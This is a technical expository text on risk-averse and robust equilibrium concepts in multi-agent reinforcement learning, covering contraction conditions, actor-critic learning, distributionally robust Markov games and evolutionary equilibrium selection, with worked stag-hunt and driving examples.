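Action values may not contain enough information to identify the equilibrium. Zinkevich and co-authors proved this in 2005 for games with two states in which two players take turns, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* recounts. Two such games can have the same action values but different stationary equilibria, each unique in its game. A player who randomises in a turn-taking game is indifferent between the actions she randomises over, so their values are equal and don't determine how often she picks each one. A quantal response avoids this problem because it turns every set of action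 values into definite probabilities.

### The risk-averse Bellman operator

Zhang and Mazumdar (2025) use this to extend the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) to discounted two-player games. They assume that the enlarged game with adversaries is α-strongly monotone, so every stage game has exactly one RQE. Let Wᵢ(R) be player i's value in the RQE of the matrix game with payoffs R, including the regulariser. The risk-averse Bellman operator T turns one set of action values into another:

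(TQ)ᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ min over P̃ of { Σ P̃(s′) Wᵢ(Q(s′)) + D_env(P̃, P(· | s, a)) }.

Applying T is one step of the backward algorithm with discounting. If Q = TQ, the RQE of the stage games form a stationary RQE of the whole game. The 2026 paper also proves the converse, that the action values of every stationary RQE are a fixed point of T.

To see when T is a contraction, take two sets of action values that differ by at most Δ in any entry. Player i's value in a stage game changes for two reasons:

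- Her own payoffs change. If her opponent's policy stayed the same, this would change her value by at most Δ.
- Her opponent's equilibrium policy changes. As in a matrix game, strong monotonicity limits this shift to 2(√A₁ + √A₂)Δ/α. If the penalty D changes by at most L times the shift, so does player i's value.

The adjustment for transition risk does not magnify the difference, just as with a finite horizon. After one update, the new action values therefore differ by at most

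γ (1 + 2L(√A₁ + √A₂)/α) Δ.

This is a contraction if

γ < α / (α + 2L(√A₁ + √A₂)).

The theorem allows equality, but the bound then only shows that differences do not grow, which is not enough for Banach's theorem.

With α = L = 1 and four actions per player, γ must be below 1/9. At that limit, the current step carries eight ninths of the total weight, so the players look barely more than one step ahead. Looking 100 steps ahead would require α to be at least 792 times L.

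A finite-horizon game needs no such condition. With these numbers, an error in later values could grow ninefold at every step, but the number of steps is fixed, and exact backward induction introduces no error.

Zhang and Mazumdar also give a Q-learning rule, which moves Q part of the way towards TQ at each update. The step sizes must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. Unlike most Q-learning, this rule applies T itself instead of learning from samples, so the players must know the transition probabilities and solve every stage game at every update. Hu and Wellman's Nash Q-learning (2003) also solves stage games, but for a Nash equilibrium. According to *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026), it converges only under restrictive assumptions.

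### No penalty meets all the assumptions

The contraction theorem requires the penalty D to be a metric. This means D must be symmetric, equal zero when its arguments are equal, and satisfy the triangle inequality, D(x, z) ≤ D(x, y) + D(y, z). But strong monotonicity also requires D to be strongly convex in the adversary's choice, which is impossible for a metric.

Let m be the midpoint between two strategies x and z. Strong convexity makes D(x, m) and D(m, z) each less than half of D(x, z), so their sum is less than D(x, z), which violates the triangle inequality. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 1 is 1, but the squared distances from 0 to 1/2 and from 1/2 to 1 add up to only 1/2.

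Giving up symmetry does not help if the penalty is twice differentiable. Near its minimum of zero, the penalty grows with the square of the distance. If we split a route into n equal steps, each step has a penalty on the order of 1/n², and the total is on the order of 1/n. By the triangle inequality, the penalty for the whole route is at most this total, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the penalty for the whole route would have to be zero.

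As stated, then, the theorem does not apply to any penalty. The proof uses the triangle inequality only to bound how much D changes when the opponent's policy changes, so we can repair the theorem by assuming that bound directly.

Even so, the repaired condition holds only when players discount the future heavily. The penalty for switching from one pure strategy to another is at least α by strong convexity, and at most √2L because the two strategies are √2 apart. Hence α ≤ √2L, and γ must be below 0.2 when each player has two actions, or below 0.15 when each has four, however noisy or cautious the players are.

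### How much foresight is possible?

Zhang and Mazumdar (2026) relax two assumptions. As in matrix games, the two player–adversary pairs can have different weights, λ₁ and λ₂, in the monotonicity condition. For entropic risk with the log-barrier, the weights must satisfy

4ε₁τ₂ > λ₂/λ₁ > 1/(4ε₂τ₁).

If ε₁τ₂ = 5 and ε₂τ₁ = 0.025, for example, equal weights fail, but any ratio between 10 and 20 works.

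They also prove contraction for this combination, whose KL penalty is not a metric. (Their other case still requires one and has the same contradiction as before.) Let A be the larger number of actions, B the range of the action values and μ the constant of strong monotonicity. Using the smaller ε, the smaller τ and the larger weight, the condition is

γ (1 + 2λ(A + B/ε)(√A₁ + √A₂)/(τμ)) < 1.

The printed formula has τ² where the derivation gives τ. If each player has two actions, ε = τ = B = 1 and the weights are equal, then μ is 1/2 and γ must be below about 0.03. Even with unlimited noise and caution, the limit on γ never exceeds about 0.08.

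This limit comes largely from how the proof measures changes in policy. KL is steepest when the opponent almost never uses some action, and the proof multiplies this slope by the largest possible shift in the opponent's policy. But a player with a log-barrier hardly changes the probability of an action she almost never uses, so measuring relative changes gives a much better bound.

Suppose both players have the same ε and τ, and the payoffs change at a rate of at most 1. Let U be the length of the vector of relative changes in a player's action probabilities. The other player's adversary chooses a distribution p of the same actions, and V² is the sum of (change in p)²/p. Differentiating the equilibrium conditions and adding up over both players gives

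Σ (εU² − UV/τ + V²/τ) ≤ Σ (U + V).

This limits U. A player's value then changes at a rate of at most 1 + U/τ, where U describes her opponent. Writing k = ετ − 1/4, we find that each update multiplies differences by at most

γ (1 + 0.75/k + √(1/(2k) + 1.125/k²)).

This no longer depends on the rewards or the number of actions, and γ can be as close to 1 as we like if ετ is large enough.

| Discount factor γ | ετ that guarantees a contraction |
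|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 55 |
| 0.99 | 5,050 |

Long foresight is therefore possible only for players who are very noisy, very cautious or both. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the guarantee requires τ above 50,000, so the players practically prepare for the worst case. A similar trade-off exists in mean-field games, where each player responds only to the overall distribution of a very large population. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) reports that strong regularisation makes the update a contraction there too, and cites the objection that such regularisation biases the equilibrium.

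These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the endless stag hunt with entropic risk about the partner, the log-barrier and ε = τ = 1, repeated updates from Q = 0 converge even with γ = 0.9. Each hunter then chooses Stag in Rich with probability 0.255. The expected total payoff is 4.74, compared with 5.45 for always hunting hare and 21.05 for always hunting stag.

### Learning with a fast actor and a slow critic

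Applying T requires the players to solve every stage game. The 2026 paper avoids this with an actor-critic algorithm, which learns policies (the actor) and action values (the critic) side by side. Each round has three parts:

1. In every state, each player and adversary takes one gradient step, using the current action values as payoffs.
2. The players play the game for K steps and record the rewards and next states.
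3. Each action value moves slightly towards the observed reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state under the new strategies.

With one learner, the critic usually updates faster than the actor, so that it can estimate how good the current policy is before the actor improves it. This does not work in a general-sum game, because one player's improvement can make another worse off, and there may be no overall progress.

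Zhang and Mazumdar reverse the order, so the actor moves faster than the critic. When the action values are fixed, strong monotonicity guarantees that gradient steps approach the stage games' RQE. If the critic moves slowly enough, the policies stay close to that RQE, and each critic update is nearly a small step towards TQ. Because T is a contraction, the action values then converge to its fixed point. The actor's step size only needs to be a large enough constant multiple of the critic's.

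The algorithm drops aversion to transition risk, which players could not estimate from the single next state used in the third part. Zhang and Mazumdar expect most of their results to carry over to transition risk, but have not proved this.

For a constant critic step size η, they prove that the expected squared distance between the current and equilibrium strategies after t rounds is at most

C₁ (1 − (1 − γ₀)dη/2)ᵗ + C₂η.

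γ₀ is the contraction factor, and d is a lower bound on the long-run probability of every state and joint action. The first term shrinks geometrically, while the second is an error that remains because the data are random. If the step sizes shrink in proportion to 1/t, the total error goes to zero, but only as a power of t.

The guaranteed rate is slow even in small games. With 10 states and two players with four actions each, d is at most 1/160. If γ₀ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, it takes about 147,000 rounds to reduce the first term by a factor of 100. The theorem also requires more than 8,000 game steps per round, or over a billion steps in total.

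Each adversary's update uses the opponent's current policy, so the players do not learn independently. The paper leaves algorithms without this requirement to future work.

### Three experiments

The larger experiments use neural networks instead of tables and learn from stored past transitions. The actor and critic networks have the same learning rate, but the copy of the critic that provides the learning targets changes slowly, moving only 0.2% of the way towards the current critic at each update.

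| | Inspection game | Cooperative gridworld | Simple Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of game | Matrix game | Markov game, γ = 0.99 | Markov game, γ = 0.99 |
| Penalty and regulariser | KL, log-barrier | KL, entropy | KL, entropy |
| ε | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| τ | Several values | 5 | 1 |
| Do the theorems apply? | If τ > 1.25, but only the matrix-game result | No | No |

None of the three experiments tests the convergence theorem for Markov games. The inspection game has only one step, and KL with entropy is not strongly monotone for any ε and τ. Zhang and Mazumdar acknowledge that some of their settings fall outside the theory and present these results as evidence that mild risk aversion helps anyway.

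In the Nash equilibrium of the inspection game, the first player breaks the rule 60% of the time and the inspector audits 40% of the time. Gradient steps settle at the RQE but not at this equilibrium. The percentages follow from the paper's printed matrix, which gives the rule-breaker 0 if caught and 5 otherwise, but the paper's text gives these payoffs as −5 and 3.

The gridworld has 25 cells, and both agents start in the same corner. Each can defect by moving to its own corner four steps away, where it must stay for the rest of the 50-step episode. The cooperation corner is eight steps away. At each step once they are there, the agents earn the rewards from the earlier example in which caution led both players to cooperate.

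Over 10 training runs of 20,000 episodes, the risk-averse agents' reward curves were similar and levelled off quickly. The curves from 10 runs with risk-neutral agents differed widely, and some did not settle. Five runs each of MAPPO and MADDPG, two widely used multi-agent algorithms, were also unstable. The risk-neutral agents kept the entropy term, so comparing them with the risk-averse agents isolates the effect of risk aversion. But the underlying game has two mirror-image equilibria, with a different agent defecting in each, so some of the variation may come from runs that reached different equilibria.

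In Simple Tag, two predators chase a faster agent around obstacles. Zhang and Mazumdar trained all three together, then fixed the faster agent's policy. The predators share the reward for a catch, so their task is purely cooperative. The table shows the final reward over five runs.

| Algorithm | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse actor-critic | 36.74 | 2.65 |
| MAPPO | 35.50 | 4.91 |
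| MADDPG | 30.20 | 9.53 |

The lead of 1.24 over MAPPO is half its standard error of about 2.5, so these runs do not show that risk aversion raises the average reward. The evidence for more consistent training is stronger, at least compared with MADDPG. The risk-neutral version of the algorithm reached a similar final reward but varied more between runs.

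## What other ways are there to build caution into equilibrium, and when does caution hurt?

In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE), an imagined adversary may choose any probabilities but is penalised for departing from the real ones. In a distributionally robust Markov game, each player instead has a fixed set of transition models close to the estimated one. The adversary may choose any model in the set without penalty, so the player maximises her expected payoff under the worst one. Researchers usually take this approach because players often learn in a simulator and then act in a world that differs from it slightly.

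Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, give an example of how a small change in a model can change the outcome of a Nash equilibrium. A fisherman plays against an agency that punishes illegal fishing, and he loses his licence after 100 punishments. The computed Nash equilibrium leads to no punishments when one parameter of the model is 0.051, but to the loss of the licence when it is 0.049. The robust equilibrium is the same for both values.

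### A set instead of a penalty

A hard set is a penalty that is zero inside the set and infinite outside it, so the dual form of risk covers both approaches. For the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the worst expected payoff over all distributions within distance r of the real one is

max over τ > 0 of { C_τ(X) − r/τ },

where C_τ is the entropic score with risk aversion τ. A robust player therefore behaves like an entropic one whose τ adapts to the gamble.

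In the earlier example with τ = 1, the adversary lowers the partner's probability of hunting stag from 0.9 to 0.14 and incurs a penalty of 1.58, which gives Stag a score of 2.15. With a hard set of radius 1.58, the adversary chooses the same 0.14 but incurs no penalty, so the score is only 0.57. Unlike the entropic score, the robust score doubles if all payoffs double.

The proof that RQE is easy to compute does not work for hard sets. It adds a multiple of the regulariser to −D to make the sum convex in the opponent's strategy. With a hard set, −D drops from zero to minus infinity at the set's edge, so no finite multiple can make the sum convex.

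### Guarding against the environment only

Shi and colleagues let the adversary choose separately for each player, state, step and joint action. This condition, called rectangularity, makes backward induction possible:

Vᵢₕ(s) = Σₐ πₕ(a | s) [Rᵢₕ(s, a) + min over P̃ of Σ P̃(s′) Vᵢₕ₊₁(s′)],

where P̃ ranges over the set for that joint action. Their sets contain every distribution within total variation distance r, so the adversary can move probability of up to r from the best next states to the worst one. The average over π is an ordinary one, which means that the players trust each other's policies completely.

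In the two-step stag hunt with r = 0.1, if both hunters will hunt stag in Rich, the adversary lowers the probability of Rich by 0.1 after every joint action, so every payoff at Start falls by 0.4. A hunter still needs to be 53.6% sure of her partner before she hunts stag, as if she were risk-neutral. A larger set can remove the incentive to reach Rich, but even then she never needs to be more than 75% sure. A hunter with τ = 1 who worries about her partner needs to be 95.4% sure. Mazumdar and colleagues observe more generally that robust multi-agent learning has dealt with uncertainty about the environment, not about opponents' strategies.

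### How much data robust players need

Shi and colleagues also use a simulator and a plug-in method. Their algorithm, DR-NVI, solves each stage game for a Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total number of samples it needs for accuracy η is on the order of

S H³ M min{H, 1/r} / η²,

leaving out logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, M the number of joint actions and r the smallest radius of any player. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than the same expression with the largest single action set in place of M. For ten players with five actions each, the two bounds differ by a factor of about two million.

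A more robust player can need less data because robustness makes her short-sighted. At each step, the adversary can move a share r of the probability to the worst state, which multiplies any difference in future value by 1 − r. One state can therefore be worth at most 1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r more than another, however long the game. With r = 0.5, that limit is 2.

Because CCE are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, later work mostly aims for robust CCE. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method whose bound depends on the sum of the players' action counts instead of the number of joint actions, but grows with H⁶/η⁴ instead of H³/η². For ten players with five actions each, ten steps and η = 0.1, this only halves the bound. The method also uses a different kind of uncertainty set, which depends on the players' policies. Wang's 2026 algorithm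 uses a simulator to avoid dependence on the number of joint actions. Wang knew of no earlier result that did this for the standard sets at every radius without extra assumptions about the data.

Other recent papers work without a simulator or a short list of states. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) studies players who learn by playing the game. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) uses linear features to handle large state spaces, and criticises earlier work for assuming that the lowest value in the game is zero. That assumption is convenient because it gives players a worst-case value for states they have never seen.

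### Doubtful rewards and noisy choices

Players may also doubt the rewards. Suppose an adversary can change the payoff of each action a player has by c(a), as long as Σ c(a)² ≤ α². Against a mixture π, the adversary does the most harm by lowering each action's payoff in proportion to its probability, which reduces the player's expected payoff by α√(Σ π(a)²). She therefore maximises her expected payoff minus a convex function of her own mixture, as a quantal responder does.

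In *Roping in Uncertainty*, McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024) prove in general that the Nash equilibria of a game with uncertain rewards are exactly those of a regularised game, where the regulariser is the most the adversary can take away from a player's payoff. By backward induction, the same holds for Markov perfect equilibria, and a similar result covers uncertain transitions.

The link gives the logit rule a second interpretation. A logit player acts as if an adversary could change her payoffs by any c(a) for which the average of exp(−c(a)/ε) over her actions is at most 1. Consider the earlier hunter with ε = 1 who thinks her partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. The adversary takes 0.38 from Hare and has to add 0.62 to Stag, so both are worth 2.62, and she hunts stag with probability 0.27. (The uncertainty set that McMahan and colleagues print for entropy has the opposite sign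 and would reward predictable play.)

Uncertain rewards also make zero-sum games hard to solve. Subtracting 4 from every payoff in the stag hunt changes nobody's choices, and makes hunting stag together worth 0, hunting it alone −4 and hunting hare −1. A game in which both players always get 0 is zero-sum. If each player in that game fears that her payoffs could be as low as in the shifted stag hunt, she plans for exactly those payoffs, so the robust equilibria are those of the stag hunt. Any two-player matrix game can replace the stag hunt in this argument, so finding a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in zero-sum games with one step. McMahan and colleagues prove the same for two steps when only the transitions are uncertain.

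The problem becomes easy again if the adversary's damage splits into a part that depends only on player 1's strategy and a part that depends only on player 2's, as with the charges c(a). This result still requires the original game to be zero-sum. The RQE result covers all games, but only for some values of ε and τ.

### Penalising variance

Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems*, look at the opposite risk, the one that comes from opponents. In their risk-averse equilibrium, each player maximises

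expected payoff − κ × variance,

where κ sets her risk aversion and the variance comes only from the opponent's mixing. The player first averages over her own actions, as in aggregate risk aversion. Everyone must also play every action with at least a small probability, so that nobody can ignore rare mistakes. Because the score leaves out the risk from the player's own mixing and is concave in her strategy, every finite game has an equilibrium.

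The motivating example has two drivers stuck behind tractors on opposite sides of a road. If both stay in lane, they get 5 each. If one overtakes, that driver gets 20 and the other gets 0. If both overtake, they get −50 each. When the other driver stays in lane 99% of the time, staying in lane equally often scores about 5 − 0.32κ, and overtaking 99% of the time scores about 20 − 47.6κ. Slumbers and colleagues conclude that staying in lane is optimal for any κ above 0.32. But their definition also allows other mixtures, and at κ = 0.32 the best reply is to overtake 46% of the time. Staying in lane 99% of the time, the most the definition allows, is the best reply only if κ is at least 1.97.

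The paper acknowledges that variance counts unexpectedly good outcomes as risk, as in the earlier coin-toss example. There can also be more than one equilibrium. In the stag hunt with a minimum probability of 0.01, it is an equilibrium for both hunters to choose Hare 99% of the time at any κ, and for both to choose Stag 99% of the time for κ up to about 3.

### Equilibrium among trained policies

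To apply this concept to Markov games, Slumbers and colleagues use policy-space response oracles (PSRO). These build the matrix game of whole policies described earlier, but only for a small set of trained policies:

1. Start with a small set of policies, such as one random policy.
2. Let every pair of policies play each other, and record the average total rewards in a matrix.
3. Compute an equilibrium of this matrix game, which gives a probability to each policy.
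4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with these probabilities.
5. Add it to the set and repeat.

The equilibrium in the third step is guaranteed to hold only against policies in the set. If the set for rock–paper–scissors contains only Rock and Paper, both players choose Paper, although Scissors would beat it every time. To guarantee an equilibrium of the whole game, the fourth step must find a true best response. If that response gains at most δ, the current mixture is an equilibrium up to an error of δ. Reinforcement learning may miss an improvement that exists, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the mixture is an equilibrium.

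The risk-averse version also uses two different measures of risk. The matrix game penalises variation in average total reward between opponents, while training penalises variation in reward from step to step. A hunter who is certain to receive 4 at one of ten steps and nothing at the others faces no risk in her total reward, but her reward per step has a variance of 1.44. So even perfect training would not guarantee a risk-averse equilibrium of the Markov game.

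The first large experiment is a stag hunt on a 5 × 5 grid. A plant is worth 2. If both agents reach the stag together, each gets 5, but an agent who meets it alone loses 2. The stag walks towards the nearest agent.

| Version of PSRO | Stags caught | Times hurt by the stag | Plants gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 28.11 | 4.42 | 1.09 |
| Risk-averse | 0.48 | 5.65 | 19.87 |

With these rewards, the risk-averse agents earned less than a quarter as much as the Nash agents, and the stag hurt them at least as often. Slumbers and colleagues present the outcome as a success because the risk-averse agents found the safe solution. Caution did help these agents when they met Nash agents, who kept hunting the stag alone and often got hurt.

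The driving experiment is more favourable. Risk-averse cars crashed in 5.5 of 50 test episodes on average, compared with at least 38.5 for the other methods, and they also earned the highest reward. They waited for oncoming traffic to pass before overtaking. A car that crashes in most episodes could probably do better by waiting, so the other methods were probably far from any equilibrium. If so, the results reflect differences in training as much as differences in the equilibrium concept.

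### Which equilibrium a cautious population reaches

In the class that is easy to compute, RQE leads equally cautious and noisy hunters towards Hare. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) finds a similar effect when risk attitude changes only how players learn and the equilibrium concept stays the same.

In their model, each of N agents currently uses one of two actions. At every step, one random agent reconsiders. She scores each action by

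(1/β) ln E[exp(β × payoff)],

where the opponent is a random member of the population. A negative β is the familiar risk aversion with τ = −β, and a positive β makes her risk-seeking. She usually switches to the action with the higher score, but sometimes makes a mistake. As mistakes become very rare, the population spends almost all its time in the state that takes more mistakes to leave. This state is called stochastically stable.

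If x is the share of stag hunters at which both actions score the same, about xN mistakes take the population from Hare to Stag, and about (1 − x)N take it back. For large N, Stag is therefore stable if x < 1/2 and Hare if x > 1/2. In our stag hunt, x is the same threshold as before, with τ = −β:

x = (e^(3β) − 1) / (e^(4β) − 1).

| Attitude | x | Mistakes to leave Hare (N = 100) | Mistakes to leave Stag (N = 100) |
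|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, β = −1 | 0.968 | 97 | 4 |
| Risk-neutral | 0.750 | 75 | 25 |
| Risk-seeking, β = 1 | 0.356 | 36 | 65 |

The switch happens at β ≈ 0.61, or at β ≈ 0.90 if bad mistakes are rarer than small ones, as under the logit rule. So risk-neutral hunters already end up with Hare, and caution only makes this outcome harder to leave.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that a symmetric two-action coordination game has exactly one such switching point if one action has the higher-payoff equilibrium and the other has the better worst case. When the same action has both advantages, the population selects it at any risk attitude, so caution does not lower the payoff. For games with more than two actions and equally likely mistakes, they give sufficient conditions for an action to be selected. If coordinating on an action earns δ more than the most any other action can earn, that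 action is selected when β > (ln 2)/δ. In the stag hunt, δ = 1, so the condition is β > 0.69, close to the exact threshold of 0.61. If an action's worst payoff is δ more than the most any other action earns against it, that action is selected when β < −(ln 2)/δ.

These results describe what happens over a very long time. If only one choice in a hundred is a mistake, even risk-seeking hunters who start with Hare may keep choosing it for far longer than any training run lasts, because 36 mistakes have to build up while other agents keep correcting them.

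### The case for optimism

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for risk-seeking in cooperative tasks. With a positive β, the entropic score equals

max over p of { E_p[X] − (1/β) KL(p, q) },

so a helper takes the adversary's place and pays a penalty for making the partner's behaviour better than it is. This can be reasonable while a team is learning. An agent may have failed with a good joint action only because her partner was still experimenting, and a cautious agent would give up on it too early.

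Constant optimism is not a general solution. In *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents estimate the whole distribution of their future reward and judge actions by its top quarter. In a one-step game, they reached the highest reward more often than agents using either of two other exploration methods. In longer tasks, always seeking high rewards did not generally help, because agents eventually have to use what they have learned.

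In the stag hunt, if the partner's probability of hunting stag is fixed and known, neither caution nor optimism can raise a hunter's expected payoff. A cautious hunter with β = −1 can lose up to 0.87 by hunting hare too often, and an optimistic one with β = 1 can lose up to 1.58 by hunting stag too often.

Caution helps a hunter who overestimates how likely her partner is to choose Stag and cannot influence that choice. If she believes the probability is 0.9 but it is actually 0.5, she gets 2 if she is risk-neutral and 3 if she is cautious. Optimism helps when the partner is also learning and wants the same outcome, because each hunter's willingness to try Stag makes it a better choice for the other. In the two-step game, two optimists who reach Stag in both states get 7.6 each instead of 4.5.

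Optimism can be disastrous when players need to avoid doing the same thing. In the overtaking game, a driver with β = 1 overtakes unless she is almost certain that the other will overtake too. If two such drivers each expect the other to stay in lane, both overtake and each gets −50.
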